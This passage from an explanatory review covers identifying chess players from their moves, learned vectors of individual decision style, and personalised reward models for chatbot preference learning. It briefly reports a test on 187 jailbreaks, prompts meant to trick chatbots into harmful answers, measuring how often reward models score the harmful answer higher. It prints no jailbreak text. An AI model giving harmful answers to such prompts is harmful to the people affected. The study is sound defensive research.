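| Recognition network | 100 | 2,844 | 98% |
| Recognition network, first 15 moves removed | 100 | 2,844 | 86% |
| Omi and colleagues, players in the training data | 100 | 47,864 | 94.4% |
| Omi and colleagues, held-out players | 100 | 10,000 | 87.6% |
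| Maia4All | 20 | 1,100 | 89% |

Maia4All's 1,100 candidates were the prototypes that its matching network had learned to tell apart, so its result says less about strangers.

Openings account for much of this accuracy. A simple record of five opening moves from each of 100 games identified 93% of the 2,844 players, because people memorise a few openings and repeat them. Without the first 15 moves, the recognition network still identified 86%, compared with 24% for the simple record. It also identified 92.6% in a test limited to players rated close to 1900, so it was not just recognising skill. Its accuracy was 54% among 41,184 players, including some with as few as 1,000 games, and it identified only 31% of top players from 2,157 candidates. The network learned from amateurs' games, and the best players' moves may also be more alike.

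Mistakes identify a player at least as well as good moves do. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only the moves that lowered a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, their networks identified 98.9% of the 400 players, slightly more than when they used all moves.

### How a weak predictor identifies people

Small differences in how well networks predict single moves can be enough to recognise a player, because recognition combines evidence from thousands of moves. Suppose a player's own network predicts 55% of her moves and another player's network predicts 50%, which is close to the real figures. In one game of 40 moves, her network gets 22 right on average and the other gets 20, but the other does at least as well more than a third of the time by chance. Over 100 such games, the averages are 2,200 and 2,000. If the moves were independent, the standard deviation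 of the difference would be only about 45, and the other network would get more right fewer than once in 100,000 comparisons.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose each network predicts a share p of other people's moves, with p at least one half, and a share p(1 + ε) of its own player's. With n candidates, the right network wins with probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of moves m satisfies

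m > (24/ε²) [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

For ε = 0.1, 400 candidates and 90% certainty, this comes to just under 20,000 moves, or about 500 games. The bound is conservative, and 100 games were enough in practice. The ln n term grows very slowly, so going from 400 candidates to 47,864, a pool 120 times as large, requires only 58% more moves. This helps explain why recognition still works in such large groups.

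Maia4All's results allow a similar estimate. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely moves. With 20 games per player, Maia4All lowered it from 4.53 to 4.30, an improvement of log₂(4.53/4.30), or about 0.075 bits per move. That is hardly noticeable in a single prediction, but over 800 moves it adds up to about 60 bits, and identifying one person among 1,100 takes only about 10. The estimate is generous, because similar positions repeat the same evidence and some of the improvement may be unrelated to the individual.

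Recognition can also use details that are useless for prediction. DriveDNA's best vector for recognising drivers made predictions of their driving slightly worse, and a chess player's favourite opening is little help in predicting her endgame moves.

### Privacy

Removing names from a set of chess games therefore does not make it anonymous. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* gives the example of a player who secretly tries out new ideas on a second account, which a program could link to her first. She could protect herself by changing her openings. When the researchers split individual players' games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two groups looked as different as games by two people. But changing openings takes effort, and her later moves would still be revealing on their own.

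A company that deletes the games and keeps only the vectors can still recognise the players from new games. Omi and colleagues do this by fitting a new vector to an unknown player's games and finding the most similar stored vector. Any service that personalises with stored vectors can do the same. The vectors may also reveal other personal information, as Schrum and colleagues' vectors did with gender. The chess researchers could not check this, because their data contained no such information.

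In all these tests, the list of candidates included the right person. In a real search it may not, and a program that always returns the closest match will then name the wrong person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest rejecting a match if even the best-matching network predicts too few of the moves. They also point out that an opponent could prepare to beat a particular player by training against a model of her.

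### What move accuracy leaves out

If a player in a certain position plays one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that always predicts the first move matches 60% of her choices. A model that picks between the moves with the same probabilities as she does reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of her choices. Move accuracy therefore gives a higher score to a model that is more predictable than the person.

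Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, propose comparing distributions of moves instead. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where P describes the player's choices, Q the model's, M is the average of the two and H is entropy. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the example, the perfect copy scores 0 and the model that always names the first move scores 0.24.

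They tested the measure on 16 great players of the twentieth century, whom they call champions. They froze Maia-2, fitted one vector to each champion and, in one version, let the model search ahead before moving. Because exact positions rarely recur, they compressed each move into a point on a 15 × 15 grid and compared how often the champion's moves and the model's moves fell in each cell.

| | Moves matched | Divergence from the champion's games |
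|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with champion vectors | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Champion vectors and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own held-out games | | 0.046 |

The vectors barely changed move accuracy and search greatly reduced it, but both improved results on the new measure. It is hard to accept this as proof of better imitation when the model picks the wrong move almost three times out of four. The measure has only 225 cells, so quite different moves can count as the same, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search and compression may just smooth the distributions. The best imitation had an average divergence of 0.101 from its champion, the same as the divergence between the two most similar champions. The champions also lived in different eras, so the measure may partly reflect changes in how everyone played.

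In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) also measured move accuracy. They trained a separate small language model on the games of each of ten modern grandmasters. On average, a grandmaster's own model predicted 48.3% of his moves, compared with 46.3% for the general model it started from. As a control, they tested the other grandmasters' models on the same moves, and these predicted 46.6%. Most of the two-point gain was therefore specific to the person rather than a general improvement from training on strong players' games. In nine cases out of ten, the probabilities the models assigned to the moves also pointed to the right grandmaster.

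The same paper reports a survey of expert players from 18 universities, 92% of whom agreed that playing style exists. But when asked to label each of the ten grandmasters as attacking, positional, defensive or creative, they largely agreed on only four. A vector may record real differences that players have no settled names for, which would make the vector hard to check against human judgement.

*Amadeus* uses a more demanding test. It holds back every game that a group of players played against each other, builds a model of each player from their other games, and checks whether games between the models resemble the real ones. A model can predict half of someone's moves and still fail this test, because small errors can lead to positions that the real players would never reach.

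### Choosing between card decks

Psychologists have long described individuals with questionnaires or the parameters of a theory of choice, so laboratory experiments can show whether learned vectors are better. The experiments also show whether learned vectors work outside games that people have practised for years.

Mendelson, Azabou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning signatures of decision making from many individuals playing the same game*, asked 1,000 people to choose among three decks of cards 300 times each. Each card gave a reward or nothing, and each deck's chance of giving a reward drifted over time. Their model has one encoder for the last few choices, one for roughly the last 20 and one for roughly the last 100. Training pushes the output of the encoder that covers the most choices to stay the same throughout a person's session, so that it describes their lasting style.

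For held-out people, the full model predicted 76% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing. The version with only the most recent choices predicted 72%. The longer record added four points, similar to the gain in chess, but this may not all reflect personal style, because earlier choices and rewards also show which decks have been paying out, which matters to anyone. Removing the training term that keeps a person's description stable lowered accuracy by only one point. Mendelson and colleagues did not compare their model with questionnaires or with a psychological theory of learning.

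### Choosing between gambles

*Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (Chen, Weng and colleagues, 2022) does include a comparison with theory. The data came from 1,205 people, who each made 64 choices between two gambles. Some gambles involved gains and others losses, and sometimes the money went to another participant. One model gave each person a learned vector of 200 numbers. Others used eleven demographic facts, such as age, education and religion, or short written answers to open questions, such as which topics interested the person most.

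The rival from behavioural science assigns each gamble a subjective value,

SV = p V^α,

where p is the probability of the outcome, V is the amount and α describes the person's attitude to risk. Take a choice between a 50% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $20. With α = 1, both are worth 5. With α = 0.5, they are worth 1.58 and 1.12, so the person prefers the likelier win. With α = 1.2, they are worth 7.9 and 9.1, and she prefers the bigger prize. The probability of choosing the first gamble is then

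σ(β₁ SV₁ − β₂ SV₂),

where σ is again the logistic function and each β depends on who gets the money. Each person has four parameters: one α for gains, one for losses, and one β each for her own money and another participant's. The model estimates them by partial pooling.

| Information about the person | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1% |
| Learned vector | 73.4% |
| Demographic facts | 73.5% |
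| Four parameters from theory | 74.9% |
| Written answers | 75.7% |

The learned vector did 3.3 points better than using no information. It did no better than the demographic questions and 1.5 points worse than the theory, which used four numbers per person compared with the vector's 200. About 51 training choices per person are probably too few to fit 200 numbers. Chen and colleagues did not test a personality questionnaire, so their study doesn't show whether a learned vector would beat one.

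The result for the written answers is surprising because a dozen words about politics or video games seem to have little to do with gambling. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers split the data by choice, so the same people appear in both the training and test data. Hardly any two people give exactly the same answers, so the text can identify a person and let the network use what it learned from their training choices. The demographic facts could work the same way. Testing on people left out of training would show whether interests predict attitudes to risk. The lead over the theory is also only 0.8 points, on about 15,000 test choices, and nearly all of it comes from gambles with losses.

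Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is easier to interpret, though it took decades of work and applies only to this kind of gamble. Its parameters also come closer to describing a person's values than the chess vectors do. If a person's β for another participant's money is near zero, then in the model she is indifferent to what the other person wins, and she can see that number and dispute it.

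## Raters of chatbot answers: one pooled reward, or a vector inferred for each rater

Companies that build chatbots collect much the same kind of data as the gambling experiment did. A rater reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to use these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, a network that learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The reward model is normally pooled, because its input includes the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity. It therefore combines the preferences of raters who disagree into a single score for each answer before the chatbot is trained.

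### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Training lowers the average of −log P(preferred over rejected) across all the recorded comparisons.

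The model allows for inconsistent choices, but it assumes that all raters share one set of rewards and depart from it only by chance. If 60 raters always prefer a and 40 always prefer b, the best fit makes the reward for a higher than the reward for b by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A hundred raters who each choose a six times out of ten would produce the same number.

### What a pooled reward learns from people who disagree

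With only two answers, a pooled reward model gives the higher reward to the one most raters prefer, but with three or more it may not follow the majority. Researchers still often describe pooling in general as a kind of majority rule. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, write that a pooled reward model follows the majority and ignores minority groups. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a systematic bias towards the majority.

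Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if data is unlimited, every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and the network can give any answer any reward. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all the rivals.

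The proof rests on what happens at the minimum of the loss, where the slope with respect to every reward is zero. Leaving out a small penalty on large rewards, this gives

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c),

where p(a, c) is the share of raters who really prefer a to c. An answer's predicted wins must therefore add up to its real wins. Raising r(a) raises every term on the left, so the answer with more wins in total must have the higher reward. It makes no difference to the ranking which rivals it beat.

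Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| | Share who prefer it to A | to B | to C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | | 0.49 | −0.80 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the pooled model ranks B first because the minority ranks A last. It predicts that 67% of raters prefer B to A, but only 49% do.

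B is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second. But the rule follows from the loss function, and the developers never chose it. It also has the awkward effect that adding C to the data moves B ahead of A, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49. The order also depends on how often raters see each pair. In this example, A would come first again if they saw B against C less than about 2% as often as each of the other pairs. Real datasets don't show all pairs equally often, so the Borda count is an idealised description of the rankings they produce.

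The paper gives an example in which the Borda count's winner is harder to defend. Answer a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has a value of 2 for everyone. A 60% majority prefers a to each of the other answers, and a also has by far the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c). But b wins the Borda count by 1.3 to 1.2, because 90% of people prefer b to c and only 60% prefer a to c.

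Pooling can also fail a minority in the way usually described. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its raters come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. The majority is spared a small inconvenience, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

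A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much. Suppose half the raters would gain 3 points from getting answer b instead of answer a, and the other half would lose 1. Then b is better on average. If the first half would gain only 1 and the second half would lose 3, a is better on average. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so no method that receives only anonymous comparisons can always find the answer with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling recovers the right order when raters' differences act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the grant matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others.

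### Why a rater might misreport

Under a Borda count, voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. In the example with three answers, the 51% who want A could claim to rank them A, C, B. B's total would fall from 1.49 to 0.98, C's would rise from 0.49 to 1.00, and A would win with an unchanged 1.02.

This works only if more than 47 of every 51 people in the majority lie. It is also risky, because C is now only 0.02 behind A. If just over 2% of all raters are minority members who pick C over B by mistake, C comes first, although everybody prefers B to C. The incentive to lie is a result from voting theory, and the paper does not test whether raters act on it. Paid raters who never meet would probably find it hard to coordinate, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot's answers might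 find it easier.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which still pools the data but gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s means that something outside the input changes how people judge the answer. More data won't shrink it, because it measures disagreement rather than a lack of evidence. A second version spreads the probability over ten fixed scores.

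The method also gives a measure for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers).

If r² is close to 1, differences between the answers account for nearly all the variation in scores, and if it is low, much of the variation comes from hidden context.

The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The hidden context was this instruction rather than the rater's own taste. At first, the models could predict the instruction from the prompt, because most of the dangerous requests were in the harmlessness half. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. With the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but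 0.53 for the mixture, so the method did detect that context was missing.

They then took 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and compared the scores of one safe answer and one harmful answer to each. They ranked the answers by mean score and also by the first percentile of their scores. Suppose a harmful answer's scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe answer's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −2.5, compared with −0.7 for the safe one.

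| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
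| Ten scores, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the first percentile nearly halved the ordinary model's failure rate but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. It also gives whoever dislikes an answer most something close to a veto. That is appropriate when answers may be harmful and caution is the aim, but less so for matters of taste. In the mean-and-spread version, an answer that a few people love can also be penalized, because their enthusiasm widens the spread as much as dislike would. The method can show that raters disagree about an answer, but it can't identify which of them a chatbot is talking to.

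### Inferring a vector for each rater

Variational Preference Learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, gives each rater a vector. It uses an encoder rather than a table, and works as follows:

1. A language model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. The encoder reads between two and eight of the rater's comparisons, each marked with the answer she preferred, and merges them.
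3. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every entry of her vector. The program then draws a vector w = μ + s ∘ ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
4. The reward model takes w and a new answer, and outputs a reward r(a, w) for this rater.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

E[log σ(r(a, w) − r(b, w))] − β KL(q(w | D_p) ‖ p(w)),

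where a is the answer that rater p preferred to b, D_p contains the comparisons that the encoder read, and q is the distribution it produced from them.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry log probability of the rater's choice, averaged over vectors drawn from q. It rises when the vector helps predict her choices. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p(w). If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the divergence for one entry is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, as it would be if her comparisons had revealed nothing. For μ = 2 and s = 0.5 it is 2.3. Like the penalty in partial pooling, the weight β sets how much the vector must improve predictions to justify moving q away from the prior.

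With a vector for each rater, the model can put A first for the 51% and B first for the 49%. It needs only one informative comparison from each rater. Comparing A with B is informative because the answer reveals the rater's group, whereas everyone gives the same answer when comparing B with C. Poddar and colleagues therefore select the questions expected to reveal the most about the vector. In simulated robot tasks, this method matched the results of random questioning with half as many questions. Raters also have much less reason to misreport their preferences, because a rater who lies mainly distorts her own reward. A developer who needs one answer for everybody still has to choose an aggregation rule.

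### Tests with simulated raters

All the raters in Poddar and colleagues' tests were programs. In the robot tasks, simulated users wanted a robot to reach different places in a maze, or to put a bowl in different parts of a house. A robot trained on the pooled reward went to the wrong place in the maze. A robot trained with per-person vectors did about as well as a system that was told each user's goal.

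The comparisons in these tasks show the order of a person's preferences but not their scale. One user's rewards could run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, which makes it hard to train one policy for both. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This is again a Borda count, but it is computed separately for each person, so it doesn't weigh one person's preferences against another's.

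There were two sets of chatbot answers. In the first, GPT-4 wrote sentences about four kinds of pet. Two types of simulated rater both liked birds most and rabbits least, but disagreed about cats and dogs. The second, UltraFeedback-P, came from a public dataset in which answers have separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated rater cared about only one quality and always chose the answer that scored higher on it. These are the results with GPT-2, a small language model:

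| Choices predicted | Pets, cats against dogs | Two rater types | Four rater types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The pooled model scored 47.2% and Variational Preference Learning scored 76.4% in a single training run with the larger Llama 2 model and two rater types.

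The gap of 25 points or more with two types of rater is partly due to the test, because the researchers removed every pair of answers on which the two types agreed. The types are equally common and always disagree on the remaining pairs, so a model that doesn't know the rater can't average above 50%. The advantage would be smaller with real raters, who agree about many things. When the researchers trained both methods on a single type of rater, the pooled model scored 77.0% and theirs scored 77.2%.

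The test raters also belonged to the same two or four types as the training raters, so the encoder only had to recognise a type. When there were two types, a two-valued code like InfoGAIL's could have represented everything there was to learn about the raters. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to make up their raters because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed.

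They did test careless answering by reversing some of the choices that the encoder read. Their method still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the choices were reversed, but the two did equally well when half were, because the choices then contained no information. A rater whose answers contain no information about her therefore gets the pooled reward, with the compromises described above.

### When the model stops using the vector

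Kim and Kim found that Variational Preference Learning can give everyone the pooled reward even when raters' answers are informative. They trained it on newer language models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and counted each vector's active units, the entries whose mean varies noticeably from rater to rater. With four rater types, 0% of units were active for both language models at every value of β they tried, a failure called posterior collapse. With the smaller language model, Variational Preference Learning predicted 57.03% of choices correctly, and a pooled model predicted 57.07%.

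The reward model is the decoder in this design, and a powerful one can do without the vector. Kim and Kim's explanation of the collapse can be followed step by step:

1. Early in training, the encoder's vectors are nearly useless, because it has to compress several long and often ambiguous comparisons into one list of numbers.
2. The reward model also receives the full prompt and answer, from which it can predict many choices. It lowers its loss by relying on these and responding less to the vector, which is mostly noise.
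3. Once the reward hardly changes with w, the first term of the objective gives the encoder almost no gradient.
4. Only the divergence term still acts on the encoder, and it is smallest when every rater has μ = 0 and s = 1.

A collapsed model is easy to miss, because it still accepts a rater's comparisons and still returns a score.

Lowering β does not reliably solve the problem, which suggests that the divergence term is not the only cause. Poddar and colleagues had already set β to zero for UltraFeedback-P. In Kim and Kim's tests with two rater types and the smaller model, 0% of units were active at the lowest β, 88% at ten times that value and 14% at a hundred times. Active units do not guarantee better predictions either. With 88% active, the model correctly predicted 62.37% of choices, compared with 62.25% for the pooled model.

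### Swapping every choice

Kim and Kim then devised a more direct test of the encoder. They swap the preferred and rejected answers in each of a rater's comparisons, which creates a fictitious rater with the opposite taste. If the encoder is working, the vector's mean should change sign, for example from (1.2, −0.7) to (−1.2, 0.7), while its spread should stay the same because the swapped comparisons are just as informative. In a collapsed model, neither changes. On the pets data, the mean reversed with the smaller language model, but the larger one collapsed.

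However, the fictitious rater also prefers the false or rude answers that everybody else rejects. An encoder could pass the test by detecting only whether someone shares the common preferences, without capturing any differences between real raters. The swap is therefore better at detecting collapse than at showing that a vector is useful.

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, uses the swapped comparisons during training. It has three parts. The first adds a term to the loss:

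½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + (η/2)(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance and η is a small weight. The cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The term is therefore zero when the mean reverses and the spread keeps its pattern, and it rises if the mean fails to reverse.

The second part lets the vector's distribution take shapes other than a single symmetrical hump by shifting and stretching it in two steps. The encoder produces extra numbers c to control these steps, and the program splits them into (c − c_swap)/2 and (c + c_swap)/2, where c_swap is what c becomes when the two choices are swapped. If c is 5 and c_swap is 1, the two values are 2 and 3. The program uses the first value for the shift because it changes sign when the choices are swapped, and the second, which stays the same, for the stretch.

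The third part uses the vector to rescale and shift the numbers that represent an answer, instead of just appending it to them as extra input. A clear vector can then change the reward a lot, and an uncertain one only a little.

| Choices predicted | Two types, smaller model | Two types, larger model | Four types, smaller model | Four types, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.25% | 62.59% | 57.07% | 57.40% |
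| Distributional preference learning | 62.22% | 62.74% | 57.04% | 57.66% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 62.37% | 62.66% | 57.03% | 57.14% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 63.28% | 63.71% | 61.56% | 62.21% |

No run of the new method collapsed at any β in the main comparison, and training took less than 2% longer. On the pets data, the new method predicted every choice correctly with both language models, while the older method was 99.7% accurate with the smaller model and 75.3% accurate with the larger.

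The gain over the pooled model on UltraFeedback-P is about one point with two types of rater and between four and five with four types. The gain for two types is far smaller than the one Poddar and colleagues reported, but the tests don't seem equally hard. A pooled model could not reach 62% if two equally common types disagreed about every pair, so Kim and Kim's data presumably included many pairs on which the types agreed. If so, their smaller figure is the better guide to what a vector might add in practice. Their raters were also simulated, from scores that GPT-4 gave the answers.

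In further tests with four types, removing the extra loss term lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%, but the larger model's only from 62.21% to 62.08%. Adding only that term to the older method raised the smaller model's accuracy by just half a point. The third part mattered most when raters made mistakes. With a quarter of the choices reversed, the smaller model scored 61.41% with that part and 58.08% without it. The smaller model's lead over the pooled model shrank to 1.2 points when each rater made two to four comparisons instead of up to eight.

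### From simulated raters to survey respondents

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts the method to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their users' data. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) applied the method to real people. They combined the encoder of Poddar and colleagues with Kim and Kim's extra loss term, and trained the resulting model on answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about subjects such as religion, politics and ethics.

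The encoder read about 130 answers from each of 848 held-out people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the model then correctly predicted 78.9% of their other answers. Accuracy fell to 72.7% with a neutral vector for the whole population and to 70.2% with another respondent's vector. Unlike in MIND MELD, another person's vector did worse than the neutral one, which is good evidence that the vectors captured something individual. On the questions that divided respondents most, a person's own vector raised accuracy from 58.7% to 71.1%.

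Xu and colleagues also had the program choose its questions one at a time and stop when it predicted that another answer would add little information. It asked an average of about eight of the 131 possible questions and kept about 94% of the improvement from using the full set of answers. Even with the extra loss term, six of the fifteen trial runs they used to choose the model's settings collapsed. Survey respondents also state their values directly, and those statements are probably easier to learn from than choices between two chatbot answers that differ in length, tone and accuracy.

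## Raters of chatbot answers: do individual weights help with real people?

Xu and colleagues' vectors predicted how real people answered a survey about their values. Choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task, and most evidence that vectors help predict those choices comes from simulated raters. Two public datasets now record which real person made each choice, but researchers have mostly used them to test models simpler than Variational Preference Learning. In these simpler models, all raters share one list of features, and a person's vector sets only how much each feature counts.

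### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe such a model, which they developed at Google DeepMind. The reward that rater h gives to answer y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h.

The shared network φ turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the reward features. Training fits these features and the raters' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. Rater h's vector w_h contains one weight per feature, and a weight is negative if the rater dislikes that feature.

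Suppose one learned feature measures length and another measures formality, and answer y scores 1 higher than answer y′ on length and 2 lower on formality. For a rater with weights (1, 0.2), the difference in reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so she prefers y with probability σ(0.6), or 65%. For a rater with weights (−1, 0.2), the difference is −1 − 0.4 = −1.4, so the probability falls to 20%.

To adapt the model to a new person, the program freezes φ. Each of her comparisons then becomes a short list of feature differences with a yes-or-no label, and finding her weights is an ordinary logistic regression. This problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. There is also no encoder that could collapse, as the one in Variational Preference Learning did.

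### Why more answers cannot replace more raters

Barreto and colleagues also asked how well a model's loss on its training data reflects its loss on the whole population. Suppose m raters each provide n comparisons, and the loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any given model, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|L − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))],

where L is the loss over the population, L_S is the loss on the training data and g = ln(2/δ). V_within is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another.

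More comparisons per rater shrink only V_within/n. V_between stays the same size however many questions each person answers, and only a larger m reduces its effect. With illustrative values of 0.04 for V_within, 0.01 for V_between and 0.05 for δ, the bound works out as follows:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
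| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |

A developer with 1,000 comparisons from 100 raters could collect 9,000 more. Collecting them from the same raters lowers the bound from 0.047 to 0.043, while using 900 new raters lowers it to 0.011. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But this would be a poor way to learn anyone's weights, because a single comparison reveals very little about a person.

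If everyone has the same preferences, a model with personal weights cannot achieve a lower loss than the best pooled model, and it will generally need more data to match it. Personal weights are therefore worth the extra data only if people disagree enough.

### Simulated tastes and stand-in people

In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters designed to disagree. They computed 13 features of each answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different raters, and always chose the answer with the higher total score. The model had to learn its own features from about 61,000 comparisons, without being given these 13.

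The team then adapted the model to 500 held-out raters. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons per person, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly. Two leading chatbots of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Its advantage over a pooled model grew with the number of training raters and with how much they disagreed. When the adapted and pooled models each picked the best of up to 40 new answers, the simulated rater preferred the adapted model's choice more often.

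Barreto and colleagues trained a pooled model, froze its features and fitted only its final layer to each new rater, but the result did no better than the pooled model. They suggest that features learned without regard to who is rating cannot capture how raters differ, although the ten comparisons used to fit the final layer may also have been too few.

Poddar and colleagues reported that Variational Preference Learning predicted 61.49% of their simulated raters' choices. The reward-feature model predicted 61.61%, so this simpler model did about as well as the older one. The choices were new, but the raters were in the training data.

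A further test used existing reward models as stand-ins for people, eight with one dataset and ten with another. Each had been trained on the preferences of many real people, so they agreed on most answers. Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three reward models differed from the majority. They then held out one reward model at a time and adapted to it with 50 comparisons. Their method equalled or beat the pooled model in most cases. They conjectured that the advantage would be greater with the people whose preferences had trained the reward models, because averaging had probably removed some of the differences between those people.

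### LoRe, and a pooled model with too little data

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed almost the same model at the same time and tested it on real raters. An existing, frozen reward model represents each answer as 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns several basic rewards, each a weighted sum of those numbers. A person's reward is a weighted average of the basic rewards, with no negative weights, so a person who dislikes what others like needs a separate basic reward for the opposite preference.

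One of the datasets was PRISM, for which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and linked each rating to a profile of the rater. Participants wrote their own prompts, many about their values or about controversial subjects. They scored up to four chatbots' answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the one they liked best. The other dataset came from raters who compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues learned the basic rewards from half of the people in each dataset and adapted to the other half. The table gives the average over both halves.

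| Choices predicted | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons per training rater | Reddit, 150 comparisons per training rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 58.0% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Pooled model | 62.5% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 61.4% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.5% |

The Reddit raters were real people, but the pooled model had too little data for a fair comparison. It had to fit 4,096 weights to 2,000 comparisons, 100 from each of 20 training raters. With 50% more comparisons, its accuracy rose by 3.7 points and LoRe's by only 0.9, which cut LoRe's lead from 5.6 points to 2.8. Each rater had about 2,000 comparisons available for training on average, but Bose and colleagues did not report the pooled model's accuracy with all of them. LoRe's remaining lead may therefore come mostly from using a small sample more efficiently.

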